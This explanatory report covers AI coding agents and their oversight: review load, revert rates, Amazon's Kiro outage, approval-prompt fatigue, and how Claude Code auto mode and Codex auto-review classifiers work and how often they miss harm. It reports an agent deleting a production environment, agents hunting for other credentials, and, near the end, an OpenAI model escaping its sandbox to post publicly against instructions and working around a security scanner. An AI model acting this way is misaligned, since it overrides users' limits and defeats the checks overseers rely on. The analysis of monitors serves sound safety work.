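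The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an AI review bot rose from about 19% to about 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were only a click on "approve". The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to about 21%.

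Some of this didn't show in the company's speed figures. The time from first commit (a saved set of changes) to merging rose through 2025 and then came back down. But among pull requests that a person reviewed with comments, the slowest tenth still took 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Overall times improved because more code was merged without that kind of review.

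The volume of AI-written code seems to be a bigger problem for review than reviewers trusting it too much. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review. The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, though those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. *Comprehension Audits* reports a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the review rates of AI and other pull requests, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted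 by contributor. Some people may work in a way that gets little review, with or without AI.

### What flat revert rates can show

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. At this company, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers who adopted AI did not increase their share of reverts. If AI were leading developers to ship more code, reviewers to read less of it, and more of it to break on a large scale, the share of reverts should have grown.

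He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. Busy developers open more pull requests of every kind, so the researchers compared follow-up bug fixes with follow-up new features. Within a week of an AI-authored pull request, the excess of fixes over features was 0.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero and decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The merge rate also stayed fairly steady, though it fell from 91% to 85%.

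Even so, the number of reverts grew. In the researchers' model, each developer submits 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts at the April 2026 level of AI use. Reverts per pull request fell, but engineers still had 40% more bad changes to notice and undo.

Reverts also miss several kinds of trouble:

- Nobody reverts a fault that nobody has noticed. The tax code that overcharges customers in one currency would count as a success for as long as it went undetected.
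- Engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and agents make new changes cheap. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones.
- The published figures count pull requests that undo something. They don't show whose work was at fault, so they can't establish whether engineers revert AI-written changes more often than others.
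- When volume is growing quickly, this month's reverts of last month's changes get divided by a larger number of new pull requests, which pushes the rate down.

He and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and conclude only that they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Their data also come from one unusually well-funded company with many new code repositories. In repositories created before 2022, the gain in output was small and not statistically significant.

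### Code that others have to change later

A change can work when it merges and still make the next change harder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba meant to measure this. It contains 100 pairs of versions from the histories of real Python projects, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents have to develop the older version in each pair into the newer one.

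The agents worked in up to 20 rounds. In each round, an "architect" agent studied the tests the program still failed and wrote up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent then changed the code to meet them. Each round started from the code the previous round had left, so a clumsy early decision could cause trouble later. Early decisions in real projects usually have many chances to affect later work. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), 145 of 200 later maintenance tasks extended, changed or depended on behaviour that an earlier task in the series had introduced.

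Chen and colleagues counted regressions, changes that make a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models they tested avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the projects. Only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, avoided them in more than half. In successful solutions, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human developers on a tool that checks conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that reflects how complicated the code is. A reviewer skimming a tidy-looking pull request could easily miss the poorer maintainability.

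These results look worse than they are. An agent that broke something in only 7% of rounds would get through 20 rounds cleanly about 23% of the time. The benchmark's instructions also forbade the programmer agent to run the tests, which a coding agent at work would normally do before submitting code. Chen and colleagues give no comparable figure for human developers, who break tests too. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones scored higher than older ones from the same company. The finding that will probably last longest is that tests on single tasks are a poor guide to how well code will hold up over months of changes.

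### More code, but not many more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) draws on data from more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, including agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions for others to use).

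The authors explain the gap by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model with a single stage shows what this implies. If code (A) and human effort (H) carry equal weight, output is:

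Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting from A = H = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have to do their part. (The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.)

This bottleneck could be good for quality if human scrutiny is keeping bad code away from users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether it is, because they measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. They found that new apps in four large marketplaces attracted no more total use in their first three months than before. The bottleneck also gives managers a reason to cut back on human review, as the company that He and colleagues studied did. With less review, more bad code is left for runtime supervision to catch.

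Even where review remains effective, each release now contains roughly twice as many commits as before, because there are 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases. When something breaks after a release, engineers therefore have about twice as many commits that could be the cause.

### Amazon's outages

One customer-facing service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that the engineers had skipped the usual step of seeking a second person's approval, and that another of Amazon's AI tools had been involved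 in an earlier disruption.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day that blamed user error but did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. It said the error was a "misconfigured role", meaning that the engineer's account had wider permissions than it should have had. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon said that it had received no customer enquiries and that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

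Amazon's account of the earlier disruption is less clear. The company told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements could both be true if something broke elsewhere in the company, but Amazon has not explained what broke.

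Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). During one, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Fortune (2026) counted more than 22,000 user reports on the tracking site Downdetector and noted that Amazon at first blamed a code deployment. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. The newspaper saw two versions of the note and reported that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting.

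Amazon again disputed the reporting, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also admitted that its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production and, according to the Financial Times, also introduced staff training. After the March incidents, it updated its internal guidance. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a report that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools. Roytburg cites documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president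 promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. A rule covering every change to those parts, regardless of who wrote it or whether they used AI, would be consistent with both the documents and Amazon's denial.

Peer review might well have stopped the December deletion, since a second engineer could have questioned it. But it takes the same attention that ran short at the company He and colleagues studied. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026), a hostile commentary, complains that Amazon has been laying off the people who would do the reviewing. Limiting the requirement to production access at least uses reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most harm.

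### Why outsiders cannot settle the cause

Amazon and the Financial Times may disagree less about what happened in December than about which cause to blame. The outage happened because an engineer had excessive permissions, an agent chose to delete things, and there was no second approval. Removing any one of these causes would probably have prevented it. Amazon is right that the permissions were dangerous with any tool, but that doesn't show how likely an agent was to choose deletion compared with an engineer.

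The answer depends on how often each kind of change causes an outage. If a company makes 10,000 changes, 8,000 of them with AI help, and four of the five that cause outages involved AI, a journalist could fairly report that AI played a part in most outages. But four in 8,000 and one in 2,000 are the same rate, 0.05%. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools. Outsiders can't check this, because Amazon hasn't published the number of changes of each kind or the number of outages. The deleted line in the briefing note doesn't help much, because someone might have removed it for being embarrassing or for being wrong.

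Amazon also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Kiro. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and an employee who dislikes being told to use AI might be quick to blame it. Quinn finds it telling that Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks, when it usually issues only a terse notice about an outage. That is a reasonable point about Amazon's public relations, but it isn't evidence of what broke the website.

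Even a company's own records can disagree about who has used AI. The company that He and colleagues studied labeled AI-authored pull requests and also logged who used its AI tools. Of 113 developers who had never used AI according to the logs, 36 had submitted at least one pull request with the AI label. Another 87 developers had submitted one before the logs first showed them using a tool. A label also stops being informative once nine in ten pull requests carry it, and it would have missed Amazon's wiki incident, because a person made that change and the AI only gave advice.

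A more useful record would link each change to the session that produced it. It would include the model and its version, who gave the task, who approved the result, the agent's trace with the documents it read, and when the change went live. After an outage, an investigator could list the changes that had reached production shortly before it and see where each one came from. In the wiki case, the investigator would find the outdated page, and somebody could correct it before another engineer received the same advice. Such records take effort to keep, and companies would have to restrict access to them because traces can contain passwords or customer data. Outsiders would still depend on the company to publish a summary or let an independent auditor examine the records.

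Surveys do not fill this gap. Engineers asked whether AI-written code has caused outages at their company have to judge the cause, often without the records they need, and they may not agree on what counts as an outage. Sponsors also have interests, since a high figure helps a company sell monitoring and a low one helps a company sell coding agents. He et al. cite a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily, and a report by Google, which sells AI coding tools, that puts adoption at 90%. Google's figure is useful for judging how many people use such tools, but neither number measures how often the tools break things.

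### Canary releases and automatic rollback

A canary release limits the damage that a change can do, whoever wrote it. Consider a shop whose website handles 200,000 requests an hour, of which 0.1% normally end in an error. A release might go like this:

1. Engineers install the new version alongside the old one and send it a random 5% of requests.
2. For an hour, a monitor counts the errors in both groups.
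3. If the new version produces more errors than a limit set in advance, a program sends all requests back to the old version. This automatic rollback can take seconds, because the old version never stopped running.
4. If the count stays below the limit, the engineers raise the share in stages until everyone has the new version.

In that first hour the new version receives 10,000 requests. A sound version would produce about 10 errors, while one that had doubled the error rate to 0.2% would produce about 20. A sound version would produce 20 or more errors only about 0.3% of the time. With 1,000 requests, however, the expected counts would be one error and two. A sound version would produce two or more errors about 26% of the time, so two errors would be very weak evidence that the error rate had doubled.

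The limit involves a trade-off. If the shop rolls back at 16 errors in 10,000 requests, it catches about 84% of versions that have doubled the error rate, but also rejects about 5% of sound ones. A limit of 20 almost eliminates the false alarms but catches only 53% of the bad versions. With 1,000 requests and a limit of four errors, it would catch just 14%. (These figures assume that errors occur independently, and that the old version's much larger share of traffic gives a reliable baseline.)

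When the check works, a bad version causes 10 extra errors an hour in the canary instead of the 200 it would cause if released to everyone. But the check works best for companies with heavy traffic. A shop with 2,000 requests an hour would need more than four days to send 10,000 of them to a 5% canary. It could send a larger share of its traffic to the canary, which would expose more customers, or settle for catching only severe faults.

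Faster coding strains canary testing as well as code review. If each test takes an hour and only one runs at a time, a team can test at most 24 releases a day. A team with three times as many changes will probably bundle them. A rollback then removes the good changes along with the bad one, and someone has to work out which change caused the problem. Running several canaries at once avoids the queue, but each gets less traffic unless they share it, and changes that share traffic can interfere with one another.

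Canaries also don't help with actions that bypass the release process. Kiro's deletion in December changed the environment the software ran in, so there was no new version to compare with an old one. The bad advice in March might have been easier to contain if the engineer's change had reached a small part of the site first. Amazon admitted that the mistake spread too far, which suggests that the change wasn't limited in this way, but the company hasn't described it in enough detail to be sure.

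### Wrong results that raise no errors

The tax code from earlier would pass this canary test. It accepts each order, calculates the wrong amount and reports success. The error count stays at 10 in 10,000 whether the amounts are right or wrong, so a longer test or a stricter limit would not help. Catching the fault requires checking the amounts.

A team can run the old and new versions on the same orders, charge customers the old version's amount and compare the two amounts. If the new release was only supposed to make the checkout page faster, the amounts should be identical. Even a handful of differences in 10,000 orders would be a clear warning, because the expected number is zero rather than 10. The comparison is less useful when the release is meant to change the tax calculation, because many differences will be intentional and somebody has to decide which ones are correct.

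Reconciliation compares the results with an independent source. The shop could recalculate each day's tax from the published rates and check that the total matches what it charged. Independence matters because if the same agent wrote the checkout code and the recalculation, both may misapply the rounding rule in the same way, and the totals would match even though the tax was wrong.

People can also check samples of orders by hand. If the fault affects 0.2% of orders, a random sample of 100 orders a day has only an 18% chance of including an affected order. Checking a few orders in every currency would reveal the fault on the first day, because every order in the affected currency is wrong. Customer complaints may eventually reveal it, but few people recalculate the tax on a receipt, and those who were undercharged are unlikely to complain.

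To refund the wrong charges after finding the fault, the shop has to know which orders the faulty version handled. If the shop records which software version calculated each order, an engineer can find the affected orders with a single query. Otherwise the shop has to know when the change went live and recalculate every order since then.

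## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Canary releases and reconciliation check software after an agent has written it. Makers of coding tools first supervised agents during their work with a simpler safeguard, the approval prompt, which asks a person to allow the agent's next action. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and people stop reading the prompts. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced an automated reviewer, so that a person has to review only a few of the proposed actions. Anthropic has since made its reviewer the default in Claude Code.

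### Why people stop reading prompts

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, so that the user can allow or refuse each one.

The text of a command may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py". It looks like a routine installation, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The way users reviewed actions contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these the agent had been free to act without prompts, a setting that people choose because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt had told the user too little. (A few reports involved both problems.)

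People were clicking through permission prompts long before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 showing that few users took in the permission screens that appear when they install an app, and that people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful with agents over time and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

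Users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its individual actions. This suggests that users review actions less carefully than plans, although they may reject a plan simply because they would have done the job differently.

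Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

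The testers had no code of their own at stake, and a developer working on a live system might well be more careful. Fatigue can explain only part of the result, since most testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Perhaps they were already in the habit of clicking "approve", or did not understand what they were reading.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people supervise reliable machines badly, based on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the machine is working. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so the process needs an automatic alarm. But somebody has to notice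 when the alarm fails, and the operator won't be paying attention to an alarm that has worked well for months.

Approval prompts can run into this problem even though they demand a response every time, because people can click a button without noticing what they are approving. Plant managers had tried something similar by making operators keep a log of the readings, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

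She also described how operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act quickly without that knowledge has only minimal information to act on. A developer interrupted from other work to approve an agent's two-hundredth command is in much the same position.

Agents fail more often than the control systems Bainbridge had in mind, so their users get more practice at spotting ordinary mistakes. But harmful actions are much rarer, and they become harder to watch for as agents improve.

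Asking a person to approve more of an agent's actions can make the agent less safe if the person runs out of attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that requests approval for five actions with one that requests it for hundreds. A person who would have caught the one malicious action among five may be tired enough to approve it by the three-hundredth request.

Asking less often only helps if the tool asks about the right actions. Suppose, using the testers' figures, that a person catches 17% of the harmful commands they see when prompts are rare and 5% when the tool asks about everything. A tool that rarely asks must then show the person at least 29% of harmful commands (5/17 ≈ 0.29) to catch as many as one that always asks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) makes the same point with a simulation of agents that handle payments. When the tool asked only about amounts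 and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and actions the tool had allowed without asking accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The simulation assumed the rate at which people tire, so its exact numbers mean little.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In auto mode, each action that the agent proposes takes one of three routes:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
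2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because version control lets the user inspect and undo them.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and the starting of further agents.

Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Many users had written such rules to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had a custom rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

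The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and it removes the results because they may contain text written by an attacker. But this means the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as the number of a job it proposes to cancel, or made it up.

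The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, including destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. Anthropic wants auto mode to block this because the tokens may belong to a different task.

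The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the code) therefore does not authorise the agent to delete the shared copies on a server.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a script started the agent and nobody is there to ask, the run ends.

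Anthropic says auto mode has stopped serious mistakes inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of containers (isolated units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, at least in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

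### How Codex's auto-review works

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies first on a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what the agent can do regardless of what the model outputs. By default, the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It must ask before exceeding these limits. A sandbox also removes the need for many approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically allowing sandboxed actions cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%.

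A person answers Codex's remaining requests unless the user turns on auto-review, which sends most of them to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. In manual mode, a person would have been prompted about the other 720. The second agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

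The review covers commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, some calls to outside applications and visits to new websites. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer should block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted places, hunting for credentials, doing lasting damage to security settings and causing destruction that may be irreversible.

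OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's, including the agent's visible messages and tool results, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. This extra information should help it work out where a file name or job number came from, but the agent's own account of events can also influence it. When Anthropic tried including such material, its classifier did worse on a test of agents that overstep their instructions.

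After a denial, the agent must either switch to a substantially safer alternative or stop and ask. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Both companies have published miss rates (the share of harmful actions that the reviewer allows) and false-alarm rates (the share of acceptable actions that it blocks). In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was deliberately vague.

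| Test | Sample | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode: real actions that overstepped the user's request | 52 | 17% | – |
| Auto mode: synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode: the dangerous commands shown to the testers | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Auto mode: vague tasks, by Ji and colleagues | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
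| Auto-review: requests that OpenAI's users had approved | not given | – | 0.9% |
| Auto-review: synthetic cases of overstepping | not given | 9.7% | – |

The 17% figure, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is based on only 52 actions. If the classifier missed nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

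Ji and colleagues chose tasks that were hard to judge, so the 70.3% is not a forecast for ordinary work. The rate rises to 81.0% when they include actions that auto mode does not send to the classifier. Their result agrees with Anthropic's account of the errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Vague instructions, which people often give, make that mistake more likely.

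Auto mode does well compared with a person clicking through prompts. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Combining the two would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%, though a careful owner of a production system might raise it much more.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may differ between modes in ways unrelated to the reviewer.

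A classifier is also easier to improve than a person's attention. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. Its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Both reviewers judge one action at a time, so they may miss harm that builds up over many ordinary steps and is visible only in a review of the whole trajectory. Trębacz and colleagues add that auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

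### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and that a reviewer catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It flags 9 harmful actions and 0.5% of 99,990, or about 500, acceptable ones. The share of alerts that are real is:

9 / (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8%

Statisticians call this a base-rate effect because the result depends heavily on how common the harm is. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add only one real alert, and the share of alerts that are real would still be about 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% instead would raise that share to about 15%.

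If a person got an approval prompt for each of the 509 alerts, that would be much better than 100,000 prompts, but more than 98% would still be for harmless actions. The person would soon learn that the right answer is nearly always "approve".

A second review of only the flagged actions reduces false alarms. If it clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real alerts, about 25 false alerts and 8 real ones remain, so roughly one in four is real. However, the two stages together stop 81% of harmful actions, compared with 90% for the first stage alone.

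Anthropic's classifier works this way, in two stages. The first stage outputs only a yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. It wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 harmful ones. (6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs.) The second stage reasons at length about whatever the first stage flagged. It cut false alarms to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised misses to 17% of harmful ones. This means the second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and kept about 89% of its correct flags.

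With 10 harmful actions in 100,000, these rates would still produce about 400 false alerts and 8 real ones. That is tolerable because most alerts go back to the agent, which tries something else, and a person gets involved only after repeated blocks. If every alert interrupted a person, auto mode would bring back part of the problem it is meant to solve.

### What review costs in delay and money

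Running the quick stage first also saves time. If it takes t₁ seconds, the slower stage takes t₂ seconds and a fraction f of actions go on to the slower stage, the average delay is:

delay per reviewed action = t₁ + f × t₂

Suppose the quick check takes half a second and the slow one takes five seconds. If f is 8.5%, the average delay is about 0.9 seconds, so 500 reviewed actions add nearly eight minutes to a run. Giving every action the slow check would add about 42 minutes.

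Waiting for people can take far longer. If each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's example waited five minutes for someone to return to the screen, the agents would lose 60 hours in total. The three stops that remain with auto-review would add up to 15 minutes. Auto-review is still slower than letting the agent run without any checks, and Trębacz and colleagues describe it as giving up speed for security.

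Each check costs money because it sends part of the conversation to the model. Anthropic keeps the cost of the second stage low by giving both stages the same text apart from the final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the checks might have a small effect on cost and delay. The company stopped charging individual and team customers for the classifier in August 2026. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, reports that it dropped the charge for its other customers in September. Customers therefore have one less reason to turn the reviewer off.

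### Watching and interrupting

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. In its February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users do this more often than new users. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

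Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising. The Decoder was more skeptical and wrote that these users don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate nearly doubled, but 91% of turns still ran without interruption.

The reasons users interrupt an agent also weaken the case that supervising it this way protects anybody. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action is not listed separately among the common reasons, though the corrections may include some cases.

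Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and Claude Code's default at the time pushed newcomers towards manual approval. Both may explain part of the trend. Many newcomers now start in auto mode, so they may never spend their first sessions reading commands. Bainbridge had a similar worry about automated plants, because their operators had learned the process by running it by hand and later operators would not.

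Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses are useful when the agent is uncertain, but they don't help when an agent acts on a wrong guess without asking, as the PocketOS agent apparently did.

### Which actions a person should approve

Supporters of human approval for consequential actions can cite PocketOS, where watching and interrupting the agent would have been too slow. They can also cite the classifier's most common error, because the classifier has to infer from a few messages what the user meant to allow, while the user already knows.

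Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. At OpenAI, Codex needs a person's approval before it connects to an unfamiliar domain, although auto-review handles routine requests.

The argument for watching agents and interrupting them starts with how much work they now do. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) argues that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last hours or run in parallel. Anthropic's February study advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic, which sells the agents, also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, all of which someone must review.

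The evidence on prompts supports Anthropic's advice, but Bainbridge's argument also applies to watching. A person who can't stay alert to a quiet dial for half an hour is unlikely to follow one agent's output all afternoon, let alone the output of six at once. Watching is realistic only if something alerts the person at the right moment, so it depends on the same monitors and is subject to the same false alarms.

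It seems best to reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo. If these are as rare as Anthropic estimated, a run of 500 tool calls would produce about four prompts, few enough to read properly. Each prompt should describe the action's effect instead of showing only the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that it should also show whether the user could recover from the action. "Permanently delete the production database and its backups" would be much harder to approve by mistake than "volumeDelete" and an ID number.

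Fewer and clearer prompts may not be enough, because about 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it. When an owner can make an action reversible, as Railway has done with deletions, doing so is a more reliable protection than having someone approve it.

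## Failures of a long-running OpenAI model that its tests had missed

Approval prompts and automated reviewers judge one action at a time, which works less well when an agent runs for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company ran into this problem with an unreleased model that it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. While a limited number of employees were using it, the model did things that its pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew the model, made changes and brought it back.

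### A result posted in the wrong place

In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to lower the learning rate (which controls how much the small model changes at each step) towards the end of training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but under the contest's instructions, participants are supposed to submit theirs as a pull request on GitHub. The model's sandbox blocked outside access, but after about an hour the model found a weakness, got out and opened a pull request on the public project.

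OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure of this training trick hurt nobody, but closing the pull request could not make the trick secret again.

In another case, the model worked around a security scanner that had blocked it, and it wrote that it was doing so both in its reasoning and to the user.

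### What the conflicting instructions explain

The conflicting instructions about Slack and GitHub may provide a fairly innocent explanation for part of what happened. A model should normally follow its user's instruction over text in a project's files. But long runs can push early instructions out of the model's view, and the contest's instructions may have been among the last things it read before submitting. The model may therefore have failed to retain the instruction "only to Slack". OpenAI did find that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and it trained this model to do better.

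But neither instruction told the model to break out of the sandbox. An employee who had forgotten about Slack would still have noticed that the network refused the connection, and would probably have asked someone. OpenAI's earlier models gave up on the pull request at that point. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, doubts that forgetting was the real problem and argues that the model put finishing the task above its user's restrictions. A reader's comment under *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post about an earlier OpenAI monitor, suggests a remedy that better fits this explanation. An agent that meets a seemingly deliberate barrier should consider whether there is a good reason for it and, if it can't find one, ask the user before working around it.

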